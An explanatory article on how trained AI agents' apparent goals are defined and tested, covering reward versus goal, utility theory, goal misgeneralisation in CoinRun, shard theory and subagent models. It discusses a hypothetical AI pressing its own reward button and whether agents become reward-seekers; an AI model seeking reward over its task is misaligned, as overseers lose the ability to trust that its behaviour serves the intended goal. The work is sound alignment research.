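# Formal definitions of learned motivations in trained AI agents, and whether they can be tested

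## Learned goals, rewards and utility functions

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent acts, a program scores the results, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Agents trained this way often behave as if they wanted something. For example, one heads for a coin, another hoards keys, and a third follows whatever partner it meets. Nobody programs these apparent wants into the agent, and researchers disagree about what they are. Some describe a trained agent as pursuing a single goal. Others, including proponents of shard theory, a research programme begun in 2022, describe it as a collection of influences on decisions that are activated by different situations. "Motivational unit" is used here as a neutral name for any such component.

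Both descriptions raise the same two questions. The first is what a trained agent's apparent goal consists of. It might be a pattern in the agent's behaviour, a quantity in its network, or just a summary that an observer finds convenient. The second is what observation would show that a claim about the goal was wrong. The vocabulary for answering these questions comes partly from reinforcement learning, which uses reward functions, and partly from decision theory, which uses utility functions. Both functions look like goals, and they are easy to confuse.

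### Policies, rewards and returns

A mouse might start in the bottom left square of a three-by-three board, with cheese in the top right. A *state* is a description of the situation, here the square the mouse occupies. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. The *policy*, written π(a | s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called its weights θ.

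The *reward function* attaches a number to each step, given the state, the action and the state that follows. On this board a move onto the cheese earns 1 and ends the episode, and every other move earns 0. The *return* adds up the rewards of an episode, usually with a discount γ that makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the shortest route takes four moves and has a return of 0.9³, about 0.73. A six-move route has a return of about 0.59.

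Policy-gradient methods, a family that includes the widely used algorithm PPO, let the policy play many episodes and then change its weights. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, each action the agent took contributes an update of this form:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make action a more probable in state s. The step size α and the return G determine how far to move them. Suppose the policy has a separate score for each move in each square, and all four moves start equally likely. The mouse goes up first and reaches the cheese in four moves. With α = 1, that update raises the probability of going up in the starting square from 25% to about 41%. If the mouse never finds the cheese during an episode, the return is zero and the weights do not change.

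A neural network uses the same weights for every state rather than storing a separate score for each square, so an update made in one square also changes what the mouse does in similar squares, including squares on boards it has never visited. The formula does not determine which similarities have this effect.

### Why reward need not be the agent's goal

In the update rule, reward appears only as a multiplier, and once training stops, the policy can run without a reward function. Alex Turner built an influential argument on these facts in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. He then argued that policy-gradient training will not, in general, produce agents that are primarily reward optimizers.

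Turner's example is an AI that learns to put rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button after each success. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the AI's tendencies to notice rubbish, grab it and carry it to the bin. Suppose the AI later works out that the button causes these updates. It could press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened choices aimed at the button, and pressing it would change the tendencies that now guide its choices. Turner expected such an agent to leave the button alone, though he allowed that capable agents would probably acquire a secondary interest in reward.

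The essay originally described reward as reinforcing whichever computations preceded it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew that wording as untrue of policy gradients in general. In his corrected version, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain kinds of situation, and these changes accumulate into structure inside the network. The correction matters for defining a motivational unit by its training history, because the update rule refers to states and actions and does not identify which computation inside the network earned the reward.

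Training selects for high reward, but Turner argued that it need not produce agents that seek reward, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the cheese is the only yellow thing on the board, then a reward-seeking mouse, a cheese-seeking mouse and a yellow-seeking mouse all score the same. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who care chiefly about it. Some theorems show that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm must converge to the policy with the highest return. Turner pointed out that these conditions fail outside toy problems, because an agent that tried every action at least once in the real world would soon destroy itself.

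This argument refutes the claim that reward is the agent's goal by definition, but it is weaker against the claim that reward will often turn out to be the goal in practice. Critics replied that features correlated with reward in some tasks stop correlating with it as training covers more tasks. A policy that seeks yellow scores poorly once some boards contain yellow traps, while one that works out what earns reward still scores well. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since the critics rank finished policies by their scores and Turner asks what sequence of training updates would produce each one. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, has likened the picture of agents as reward-seekers to Newtonian mechanics and Turner's picture to general relativity. On that comparison, the reward-seeking picture is a first approximation that is good enough for most purposes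 but fails in particular cases.

Turner has since moved some way towards his critics, and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. His reason is that a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reward-directed reasoning may already be present for training to strengthen. This changes his view of what training tends to produce, but does not affect the distinction between a reward function, which is part of the training procedure, and a goal, which, if it exists, belongs to the trained agent.

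### What a utility function represents

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the quantity of interest is expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines for an act A as

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A. The encyclopedia's example is whether to take an umbrella. Give being wet a utility of 0, being dry but encumbered 0.7, and being dry with free hands 1. If the chance of rain is 40%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 and taking it has 0.7, so taking it is the better choice.

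Few people could report such numbers by looking inward. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an observer can recover them from choices alone. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and it requires four things of those preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
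- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both options does not change which one the agent prefers.

If the preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. To construct it for the mouse, we can assign a utility of 1 to cheese, its favourite outcome, and 0 to getting nothing. If the mouse is indifferent between getting a crumb for certain and a 40% chance of cheese, the crumb has a utility of 0.4.

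The scale is arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by ten and adding seven gives a new function that represents the same preferences. So the 0.4 has meaning only relative to the two endpoints, and the theorem gives no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's. The theorem also doesn't show that any particular agent, let alone a trained network, has preferences that meet the four conditions, or imply that a number called utility exists inside the agent. For example, a mouse that looked up every choice in a printed table would have a utility function in this sense, provided the table was consistent.

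In *Decision Theory*, Lara Buchak separates two disputes among philosophers about utility. One is whether preferences define an agent's utility function or only provide evidence of it. The other is between what she calls psychological realism, the view that utility corresponds to something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, and formalism, the view that it is only a convenient way to represent preferences. Functionalists hold both that preferences define utility and that utility is real, because they take utility to consist at least partly in its role in preference.

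Realists and formalists disagree about what would make a claim about a trained agent's goals false. To a formalist, "this agent maximises U" summarises the agent's choices and is false only if they do not fit U. A realist could accept that every choice fits U and still reject the claim because nothing in the network corresponds to U. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Redwood Research, 2025) openly takes the formalist side. It defines a motivation as something that votes for the actions it believes will lead to some result X, which can be as simple as a closing bracket after an opening one. It presents this as a model of the AI's inputs and outputs, and does not assume that any mechanism inside the AI is structured like a motivation or a belief.

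### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) made the distinction between reward and goal a matter of experiment, using an arcade-style video game called CoinRun. The agents trained on freshly generated levels, so memorising one route would not help. An agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. In the training levels the coin always sat at the far right, next to a wall, so "reach the coin" and "go right" called for the same behaviour. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ran past the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

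This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The reward function was correct throughout, but both goals earned the same reward in the training levels. When the researchers randomised the coin's position in 2% of those levels, the agents went for the coin far more often.

The agents might have learned to go right or to go to the wall. The researchers tested this by building levels with an end wall the agent could walk through. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should stop there or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, the component of the same model that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of the coin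 made no discernible difference to its estimates. The policy and the critic had thus learned different proxies for the coin, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have led to the wrong prediction of its behaviour.

Even "go right" does not fully describe the agents' behavior. The researchers calculated how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it somewhat less often. The coin may still have influenced them slightly, which a description with a single goal leaves out.

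Langosco and colleagues formally defined pursuing the wrong goal by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ. In the first, an agent pursues some reward function R, so paths that score well on R are more probable. In the second, the path comes from a "device", a fixed policy with no goal. Averaging over all candidates of each kind, weighted by their prior plausibility, gives the path's probability under each explanation, p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new setting and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. In a small gridworld, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The researchers acknowledged that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments and that systems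 made of several agents do not fit the scheme naturally. The second limitation is also a problem for single trained agents if they are themselves collections of units.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) proposed a definition that does not require reinforcement learning. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the model has the capabilities the intended goal requires but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal instead. Behaviour may be consistent with several goals at once. The definition explicitly does not require the model to have an internal representation of a goal or any desire to pursue it.

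An adequate description of an agent's goals has to cover when it pursues each thing and how strongly, as well as what it pursues. In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent in a gridworld earns a point for each apple, loses one whenever a monster catches it, and can pick up shields for protection. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters are around and apples once they are gone. They trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. By the later steps, it had often destroyed all the monsters. It still collected shields at the expense of apples, but less consistently than an agent that always preferred shields would have. It had only partly learned to base its choice on whether monsters were present.

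### Four demands on a definition

These cases suggest what a definition of a motivational unit should provide.

1. It gives the type of object the unit is. A policy turns states into action probabilities, a utility function ranks outcomes, and a circuit is a physical part of a network's computation. Evidence that one of them exists is not automatically evidence for the others.
2. It comes with a way to find the unit, whether from behaviour, from the network's internals or from the record of training. The comparison of agents with devices does this on a small grid and fails to do it on a large one, for want of computing power.
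3. It rules something out. "Go to the wall" ruled out walking through the wall and carrying on, which is why 114 episodes could count against it. If an observer may add a new clause to the goal after every surprise, no behaviour can count against it.
4. It predicts behaviour in new situations. "Reach the coin" and "go right" fit the training levels equally well, so the useful evidence comes from levels where the coin has moved, and a prediction made before anyone runs those levels carries more weight than an explanation supplied afterwards.

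## Shards as context-triggered influences on decisions

In a 2022 essay on human values, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner defined shard theory's unit of motivation, a shard of value, as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". Their main example is a baby who tastes juice. The sugar sets off reward circuitry that the baby was born with, and the reward strengthens the mental steps that came just before it, such as noticing the pouch and reaching for it. After enough of these episodes, the baby tries to drink juice in similar situations. The juice-shard is all the learned influences that steer the baby towards juice.

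*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) is a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoc. It uses friendship as an example. A friend's smile sets off a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, like deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. CHAI describes shards as influences on decision-making, which the one-sentence definition leaves implicit. With that addition, the definition has four parts: a shard is a computation, context triggers it, it influences decisions, and it results from similar past reinforcement.

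### The four parts of the definition

A shard is a computation inside the agent, whereas a motivation in Redwood Research's model is only a pattern in inputs and outputs. Shard theorists could therefore be wrong to attribute a juice-shard to a baby that reached for juice on every expected occasion, if no identifiable process in its brain were responsible. The word "computation" is somewhat ambiguous, but the juice-shard has to persist while the baby sleeps, so it is more like a stored disposition than a burst of activity. The disposition is held in synapses or in a network's weights, and it produces activity when something triggers it.

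The part about context excludes very little by itself, since every policy depends on the state. That state can include internal triggers such as hunger. *Subjective functions* (2025), a paper on agents that select their own goals, points out that modellers can move hunger out of the agent and into the state of the environment. A baby's policy is then an ordinary function of a state that includes an empty stomach. Even an agent with one fixed goal is context-dependent in this sense, because a cheese-seeking mouse goes left when the cheese is on the left. "Contextually activated" therefore distinguishes shards only if it means that a particular part of the agent is active in some situations and inactive in others.

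Almost everything in a brain influences decisions. The baby's ability to recognise edges and colours helps it find the pouch, and reward may have sharpened that ability, but we would not call edge detection a motivation. The juice-shard differs because it favours some options over others. Pope and Turner call this bidding. When the juice-shard is active, it fires in ways that would have made juice-getting plans more likely in the past. The definition does not specify how strongly a piece of perception must favour some options to count as a motivation.

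Pope and Turner's definition uses reinforcement history to limit shards to what the agent has learned and to group computations that trace back to similar rewards into the same shard. Tracing them is hard because a policy-gradient update does not identify the computation that earned the reward. The definition also includes no measure of similarity, so the number of shards in an agent depends partly on what the observer counts as similar. If the sugar in juice and the sugar in a biscuit count as similar, the baby has one sugar-shard, and otherwise it has two.

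Small changes in wording also change what counts as a shard. In Leon Lang's *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023), a shard is roughly a set of context-triggered computations that were useful for steering towards reward in the past, even if they no longer are. For example, someone who came to like the sight of apples because it led to apples might later buy paintings of them. If an agent does something pointless just before it does something that earns reward, the learning algorithm will probably strengthen both actions. Lang notes that the pointless habit is then part of the agent but not part of any shard, since it was never useful. On Pope and Turner's wording, it would belong to a shard because it came from the same reinforcement as the useful action.

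### Values, reflexes and subshards

The term "shard" is broader than the everyday word "value". Few people would list donuts among their values, so Pope and Turner speak of a donut-shard instead. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that values influence both which plans come to mind and how a person ranks them. For example, someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters rescuing her, and probably not of an explosion that throws her body clear. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that habit and ease also influence which plans come to mind. Pope answered that values differ mainly in that other people approve of them and the person endorses them. People want to remain good, whereas a programmer who is better at Python than at JavaScript has no wish to preserve that difference. The 2022 definition doesn't require endorsement, so a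 person can have a shard they would rather not have.

A learned reflex can be a shard. David Udell, who wrote an early overview of the theory, said that a simple shard might be just a routine that carries out a fixed behaviour after a certain observation. An innate reflex is not a shard, because reinforcement did not produce it. Many real reactions are partly innate and partly learned. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, gives disgust as an example. He thinks the reaction itself, a partly involuntary set of muscle movements and feelings, is innate, while the concept of disgust and most of the situations that evoke the reaction are learned. Only the learned triggering could be a shard, and only if reinforcement produced it.

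A subshard is a component of a shard with its own trigger, such as a tendency to grab a pouch that is within reach. Turner has also used the word as a substitute for "circuit". He has said that subshards are not agents, so a desire for power, for example, belongs to the broader agent, and subshards implement pieces of it. In a comment that Turner has quoted, Charles Foster argued against positing smaller agents inside the agent, because a theorist would still have to explain how they make decisions, and the explanation must eventually reach parts that are not agents.

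### Shards and subagents

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside the shard theory team, summarised the theory in nine theses in December 2022. The first is that agents are well modelled as being made of shards, which he explained by comparing this model with rival ones. A rational-agent model has one preference ordering and a good search for the best option. On the shard model, a baby may instead flip back and forth between an interesting adult and a juice bottle, because separate influences pull it in different directions. In a subagent model, several components each maximise their own utility function. Chan wrote that shards need not be that rational, and that some are inactive most of the time. He added that subagent models often allow evolution to install a desire directly, whereas shards have to be learned.

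Kaj Sotala, who had written a series of essays on multi-agent models of the mind, objected that subagents in his sense can also be dormant most of the time. Some of them are "habitual": they mostly carry out reinforced strategies and do little planning. They send competing bids to a mechanism that picks a winner, partly based on which subagents have predicted successfully before. Chan agreed that this was close to shard theory, but found "habitual subagent" an odd phrase, since "agent" implies some pursuit of goals. Sotala said he had drifted towards words like "parts" and "subsystems" for the same reason. Since subagents in Sotala's sense can be dormant and habitual too, neither trait distinguishes a shard from a subagent. The remaining difference is whether the unit must pursue its own goal, as a subagent with a utility function does.

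Turner guessed that even the most advanced shards lack private world models, meaning models of how things work that one shard could consult mostly independently of the others. He did not want readers to imagine shards as little people in the head, though he said he knew little about how advanced shards behave. A reader replied that people who are upset recall bad memories more easily, so different emotional states seem to activate different memories along with different shards. On that view, the memory that licking juice tastes sweet is both a small world model and part of the juice-shard.

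Researchers could investigate this by changing a network's internal record of where the juice is and seeing whether all behaviour that depends on the location changes, or only the juice-seeking. The result would not settle whether shards are agents, because a unit could pursue a goal while sharing its world model with other units. Chan's account of the theory includes some shards that pursue a specific goal strategically in all contexts and others that are little more than reflexes. Turner therefore claims only that shards need not be agents, which allows that some are.

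### What type of object a shard is

Chan's second thesis is that shards are generally about concepts in the agent's world model, more than about raw sensations or reward. A baby with a juice-shard, for example, should respond to an unfamiliar carton once it recognises the contents as juice, while a baby that had learned only to respond to a certain colour would not. Chan allowed that some shards may instead be about seeking or avoiding particular sensations.

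His third thesis is that active shards bid for plans in ways shaped by reinforcement. They influence a planner rather than voting on actions directly. If recalling the taste of juice has tended to make the planner produce plans for getting juice, reinforcement will train the juice-shard to bring up that memory at useful moments. If the shard has never drawn the planner's attention to the pouch, it is no more likely to do so than to take any other random step. On this account, a shard normally does no planning or search of its own. Chan found no specific claims about what form the bids take, how the planner works, how much weight each shard has, or how bids become an action.

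In 2023 Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, asked Turner about the "type signature" of a shard. In programming, a type signature specifies the kinds of input a function accepts and the kind of output it returns. Krakovna understood what kind of object a utility function is, but asked whether a shard was a policy, a utility function restricted to a particular context, or something else. Turner has used the same phrase in explaining the name "shard", and gave the type of human values as contextually activated influences on decision-making. This description specifies the input, a context, but not what an influence is.

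If a shard is defined as a policy, an observer can compare its action probabilities directly with behaviour, and a rote habit counts as a shard. But a policy gives probabilities in every state, including those where the shard is supposed to be inactive, so the definition would need a separate rule for switching the shard off. The definition would also make the first thesis almost trivial. Chan remarked that an agent's policy can nearly always be split into fragments, even if the agent is rational. He doubted the stronger claim that the fragments care about different things, which did not match his own inner experience.

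If a shard is a utility function restricted to a context, it ranks outcomes, and this supports predictions about flexibility. If someone puts the juice pouch on a shelf, a baby that ranks juice highly should look for another way to get it, whereas a grabbing habit gives no reason to expect that. The context can limit when the ranking has influence but not which outcomes it covers, because a juice-shard that becomes active in the high chair may favour going to the kitchen. Utility scales are arbitrary, so weighing juice against toys when both shards are active requires numbers that neither ranking contains. Formal subagent models add these numbers as weights.

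Udell's formulation is close to this second answer. He called shards "factored utility functions" because he thought a complete human utility function would hold too much information for a brain to represent. The brain instead has separate computations, each triggered when a relevant opportunity appears. On this view, shard theory extends the standard rational-agent model to agents with limited computing power. That view fits poorly with Udell's remark that a simple shard may be a rote routine, because a collection of routines need not combine into a consistent ranking.

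The last option, "something else", is the closest to how neural networks work. In the version that Lang reports, active shards run largely independently, and each produces large log-probabilities for the actions it favours. The network's last layer adds these contributions and turns the totals into action probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each total and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the baby can grab the juice, turn to an adult or sit still, and each action starts with a score of 0. The juice-shard adds 2 to grabbing, and a shard for company adds 1 to turning. The probabilities are then about 67% for grabbing, 24% for turning and 9% for sitting still. If someone hides the juice and the juice-shard becomes inactive, the probabilities change to about 21%, 58% and 21%.

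A set of adjustments to action scores is specific enough for researchers to look for in a network. But defining shards this way means that they vote on actions, which contradicts Chan's third thesis. In a toy example, Chan instead gave each shard a single number, and these numbers set the odds that the agent will follow one shard rather than another. Lang neither accepted nor rejected the summed-score account, and recommended examining the internals of policy networks to test it.

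### The missing procedure

Chan concluded that shard theory had no very precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards from a description of the agent. He was unsure how he would find a shard in a neural network or even in himself. He urged the theory's proponents to produce a formal version, however simple.

Lang separated the claims of shard theory that mention shards from those that do not. Someone who finds the concept of a shard useless can still accept that people learn most of their complex values during their lifetimes, or that a trained agent depends on its starting weights, exploration and curriculum as well as its reward function. The claims that need shards grow more speculative, from the idea that shards are inactive most of the time to the idea that they bargain their way to a single utility function. Lang thought that the definition of a shard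 predicted little about a policy-gradient agent, since it only names some of the computations that training has strengthened. The definition has more content when applied to humans, because nobody knows for certain that human brains learn in roughly this way.

Jacob Drori's *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* (2025) attempts to supply the missing procedure. A researcher would record many of the weight updates that a network undergoes during reinforcement learning and train a sparse autoencoder on them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a dictionary of patterns and reconstructs each input from only a few of them. Each pattern in the dictionary is a shard. Updates that use the same pattern count as similar, and one update can use several patterns. Drori proposed this experiment without running it. He calls his choices somewhat arbitrary and lists practical obstacles. Each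 update contains one number for every weight being trained, so storing enough updates takes a great deal of memory, and a few patterns may not be enough to reconstruct an update.

The proposal replaces similar rewards with similar weight changes, but similar rewards can produce different weight changes. The same sip of juice might change a network differently early in training than later, which would split the juice-shard. Researchers would also have to check what each pattern does, because an update that only improved the network's vision could also produce a pattern. The everyday definition has barely changed. In January 2026, the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Shard Theory* still described shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations".

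### Four hard cases

A thermostat switches on the heating when the room gets cold. It responds to context and determines an action, but it has no shard because reinforcement didn't produce it. If reinforcement learning trains a small network to control the heating in the same way, that network does have a shard. If an engineer calculated the same weights and typed them in, the resulting network would be identical but have no shard. No test of the two finished networks could tell them apart, so the definition is hard to apply to an agent whose training nobody recorded. It is also unclear how the definition applies to language models, which learn from text before reinforcement learning starts. Drori notes that many people expect the later training mainly to boost or suppress circuits that already exist. Reinforcement would then have changed the strength of these circuits without creating them,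 and it is unclear whether that makes them "downstream" of reinforcement.

Two shards can share a circuit, because a shard is defined as a collection of computations and two collections can overlap. For example, the baby uses the same circuit to reach for juice and for toys, and both kinds of reward have strengthened it. This overlap makes shards harder to count and to test. A researcher who disabled the juice-shard would also impair the baby's play, and might wrongly conclude that a single shard was responsible for both juice-seeking and play.

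One motivation can also have two triggers. Suppose the baby goes for juice both when it sees a pouch and when it hears the word "juice". If sugar reinforced both responses, they are two subshards of one juice-shard. But if a parent's smile reinforced the response to the word, the two responses come from different kinds of reward and belong to different shards, even though both end with the baby drinking juice. Sorting by reinforcement history can thus separate influences that an observer would describe as wanting the same thing. It can also group influences that seem to have different aims. In CHAI's example, telling a joke and deciding to see a friend both belong to the friendship shard because both led to the smile, though the joke might also serve other purposes.

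Shards are supposed to be contextual, so it is unclear whether a motivation that is always active counts as one. If it does, an agent with a single goal is an agent with one shard, and the definition no longer separates shard theory from the view it was meant to replace. If it does not, a shard stops being one as soon as it generalises to every situation. That would be awkward for shard theorists, who expect strategic shards to gain control over time. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a discussion from March 2026, one participant was still unsure whether the theory describes only an intermediate stage or continues to hold after such shards take over. Turner or Pope could reply that activation comes in degrees and that even a motivation that is always active varies in strength, but they would then need a way to measure that strength.

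### How the definition meets the four demands

The 2022 definition partly specifies what type of object a shard is. It places shards among an agent's internal computations, so they are not just summaries of behaviour, but it leaves open what they output. It also gives no method for finding them. Drori's procedure would provide one for neural networks if someone showed that the patterns it finds influence the network's decisions.

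The definition also rules out little. In the discussion under the original essay, a co-author said the best way to falsify the theory was through its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain does not do reinforcement learning. He said the theory did not exclude wide ranges of values, because different reinforcement histories can produce many different arrangements of shards. The definition is easier to test when combined with the claim that all complex motivations are shards. A baby that had never tasted anything sweet but still went to great lengths to get juice would then be evidence against the combined claim, unless someone could identify a similar enough earlier reward.

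Predictions about new situations also depend on similarity. Shard theorists can predict that the baby will be drawn to juice most strongly in surroundings like those where it was rewarded before. But two shard theorists could disagree about what the baby will do when it first sees juice in a glass, without either of them contradicting the definition.

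## Motivational units as subagents with utility functions

Krakovna asked Turner what type of object a shard is, and remarked that nothing she had read ruled out modelling shards as contextually activated subagents with utility functions. She gave no equations, but standard formulas from reinforcement learning offer a natural way to formalize her idea. The resulting model is precise enough to show when a group of subagents behaves differently from an agent with one goal, and when the two descriptions are equivalent.

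### The context-weighted subagent model

Suppose an agent has several units, and unit i has a utility function uᵢ(s, a) that attaches a number to each step, just as a reward function does during training. For a juice unit, the number might be 1 for each sip and 0 for everything else. Choosing between actions also takes a prediction of what will follow each one, so the unit's score for action a in state s is the total utility that it can expect:

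Qᵢ(s, a) = E[uᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γuᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²uᵢ(s₂, a₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s and a₀ = a

The context c sets a weight gᵢ(c) for each unit. The agent adds up the weighted scores and turns the totals into probabilities with softmax:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ gᵢ(c) Qᵢ(s, a))

A unit whose weight is zero has no influence, which is how the model represents a dormant shard.

The summed-score account that Lang reported has the same form, but it lets a shard add any number to any action's score. In the subagent model, the numbers have to come from a ranking of outcomes and a prediction about the future, so the model leaves out the reflexes and rote routines that shard theorists also count as shards.

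The weights depend on the arbitrary scale of each utility function. Doubling every number in uᵢ and halving gᵢ leaves the policy unchanged, so it means little to say that the juice unit has a higher weight than the toy unit. It is meaningful to compare the same unit's weight across contexts, such as saying that the juice unit has twice the weight in the kitchen that it has in the hall.

### Switching and blending

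The formula blends the units, since every active unit affects every choice. In Chan's toy example, the agent instead switches between shards. A number for each shard sets the odds that the agent will follow it, and the agent then acts as it would if it had only that shard. Both are reasonable readings of "contextually activated", but they predict different behaviour when a compromise is available.

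Suppose a baby can crawl to the juice, to the toy box or to a high chair with a little juice and one toy. The juice unit scores the juice at 3, the high chair at 2 and the toy box at 0. The toy unit scores the toy box at 3, the high chair at 2 and the juice at 0. Both units have a weight of 1.

| Destination | Blending | Switching, with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Juice | 21% | 37% |
| High chair | 58% | 26% |
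| Toy box | 21% | 37% |

Under blending, the baby usually goes to the high chair, because it has the highest total. Under switching, the high chair is the least likely destination, because neither unit ranks it first.

Engineers have built blended agents deliberately. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, described an agent whose subagents each have their own reward function and send their scores for every action to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. They considered this better than having subagents recommend actions. The high chair shows one reason, since no subagent would recommend it if each could recommend only its highest-scoring action.

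More recently, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, gave an agent a separate learner for each of several bodily variables that it had to keep in balance. This agent learned from less experience than one with a single network, needed little artificially added exploration and coped better with disturbances outside its training conditions. Such results show that an agent made of subagents can work well, but they are weaker evidence that ordinary training produces subagents, because the designers built them in.

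### When the units reduce to one utility function

If the weights never change, the units can amount to a single goal. Suppose that all units use the same discount γ, and that each computes its scores for the policy π that they jointly produce. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

Σᵢ gᵢ Qᵢ^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a), where Q^π is the score for the single utility function U = Σᵢ gᵢuᵢ

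*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* proves this in a few lines.

The proof in that 2022 paper holds for any policy, provided every component evaluates the future under the same policy. An agent with a juice unit of weight 2 and a toy unit of weight 1 therefore acts exactly like an agent with one utility function that gives juice twice the weight of toys, and no behavioural experiment could distinguish the two descriptions. A realist about utility could still ask whether the network computes two scores or one, but a formalist would see no further question.

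The condition about the joint policy matters because subagents can learn their scores in two ways. Russell and Zimdars compared them. In the learning rule called Sarsa, a unit updates its score after each step as follows:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α[uᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the whole agent takes there, whichever units favoured it. Q-learning replaces Qᵢ(s′, a′) with the unit's highest score for any action in s′, as though that unit alone will choose the agent's later actions. Russell and Zimdars found that Sarsa units produce the best policy for the summed rewards, but units that use Q-learning separately do not. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses their term, the "illusion of control", for the Q-learning units' error of assuming sole control.

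*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows how this error affects behaviour. In its simplest example, an agent can achieve goal 1, achieve goal 2 or wait, and achieving either goal ends the episode. Suppose each goal is worth 1 and γ = 0.9. Going for a goal scores 1, because one unit gives it a score of 1 and the other gives it 0. Waiting scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each unit's score assumes that the agent will go for that unit's goal on the next step. The scores are the same on every step, so an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action waits forever. With softmax and weights of 1, the agent waits on about 53% of steps until it goes for a goal. If both units used the joint policy, waiting would score at most 0.9 and the agent would go for a goal at once.

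The same thing can happen in space. Suppose an agent is against a wall, with three fruits equally far away in the other three directions. A step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two. If each unit scores actions as though it will control the agent from then on, and γ is above 0.5, walking into the wall scores higher than a step towards any of the fruits.

Laroche and colleagues also tested this in Pac-Boy, a maze game with two roaming ghosts and 75 places where fruit can appear, with one unit assigned to each place. With γ = 0.9 and scores that assumed each unit had sole control, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With scores based on a prediction of the joint policy, it learned to play almost perfectly, even though each unit saw only the agent's position and its own fruit. The researchers' proof that this second method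 finds the best overall policy did not cover this case, because it assumes that every unit sees the full state. Lowering γ to 0.4 also stopped the agent from standing still, but it then overlooked distant fruit once the researchers added noise to the rewards.

A claim that an agent contains subagents therefore needs to specify how each subagent predicts the future. If the subagents predict the joint policy, have constant weights and share a discount, they are equivalent to a single goal, the weighted sum of their utility functions. They do not reduce to that sum if each one assumes it has sole control. Hesitation between two good options would be a sign of subagents that assume sole control, but not proof, because an observer could always invent a utility function that favours standing still.

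### Changing weights and dynamic inconsistency

Shard theory holds that the weights do change with context. For example, a person walking to a café for a salad may pass a doughnut shop on the way. Their doughnut unit gives a doughnut a utility of 1 and a salad 0, and their health unit does the reverse. At home, the doughnut unit has a weight of 1 and the health unit a weight of 2, so the salad leads by 2 to 1. In front of the shop window, the doughnut unit's weight rises to 3, so the doughnut leads by 3 to 2. The person eats the doughnut, despite having planned to pass it and having learned nothing new since. This is *dynamic inconsistency*, a change in an agent's ranking of the same outcomes as it moves through a task, without new information.

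A single utility function can depend on context without causing this. If doughnuts are more enjoyable when one is hungry, the function can assign a higher number to doughnuts eaten while hungry, and a planner using it would account for the extra enjoyment before leaving home. In the context-weighted model, however, the present context reweights everything a unit predicts, including outcomes far in the future. The walker chooses the doughnut at the window over a salad an hour away only because they are standing at the window.

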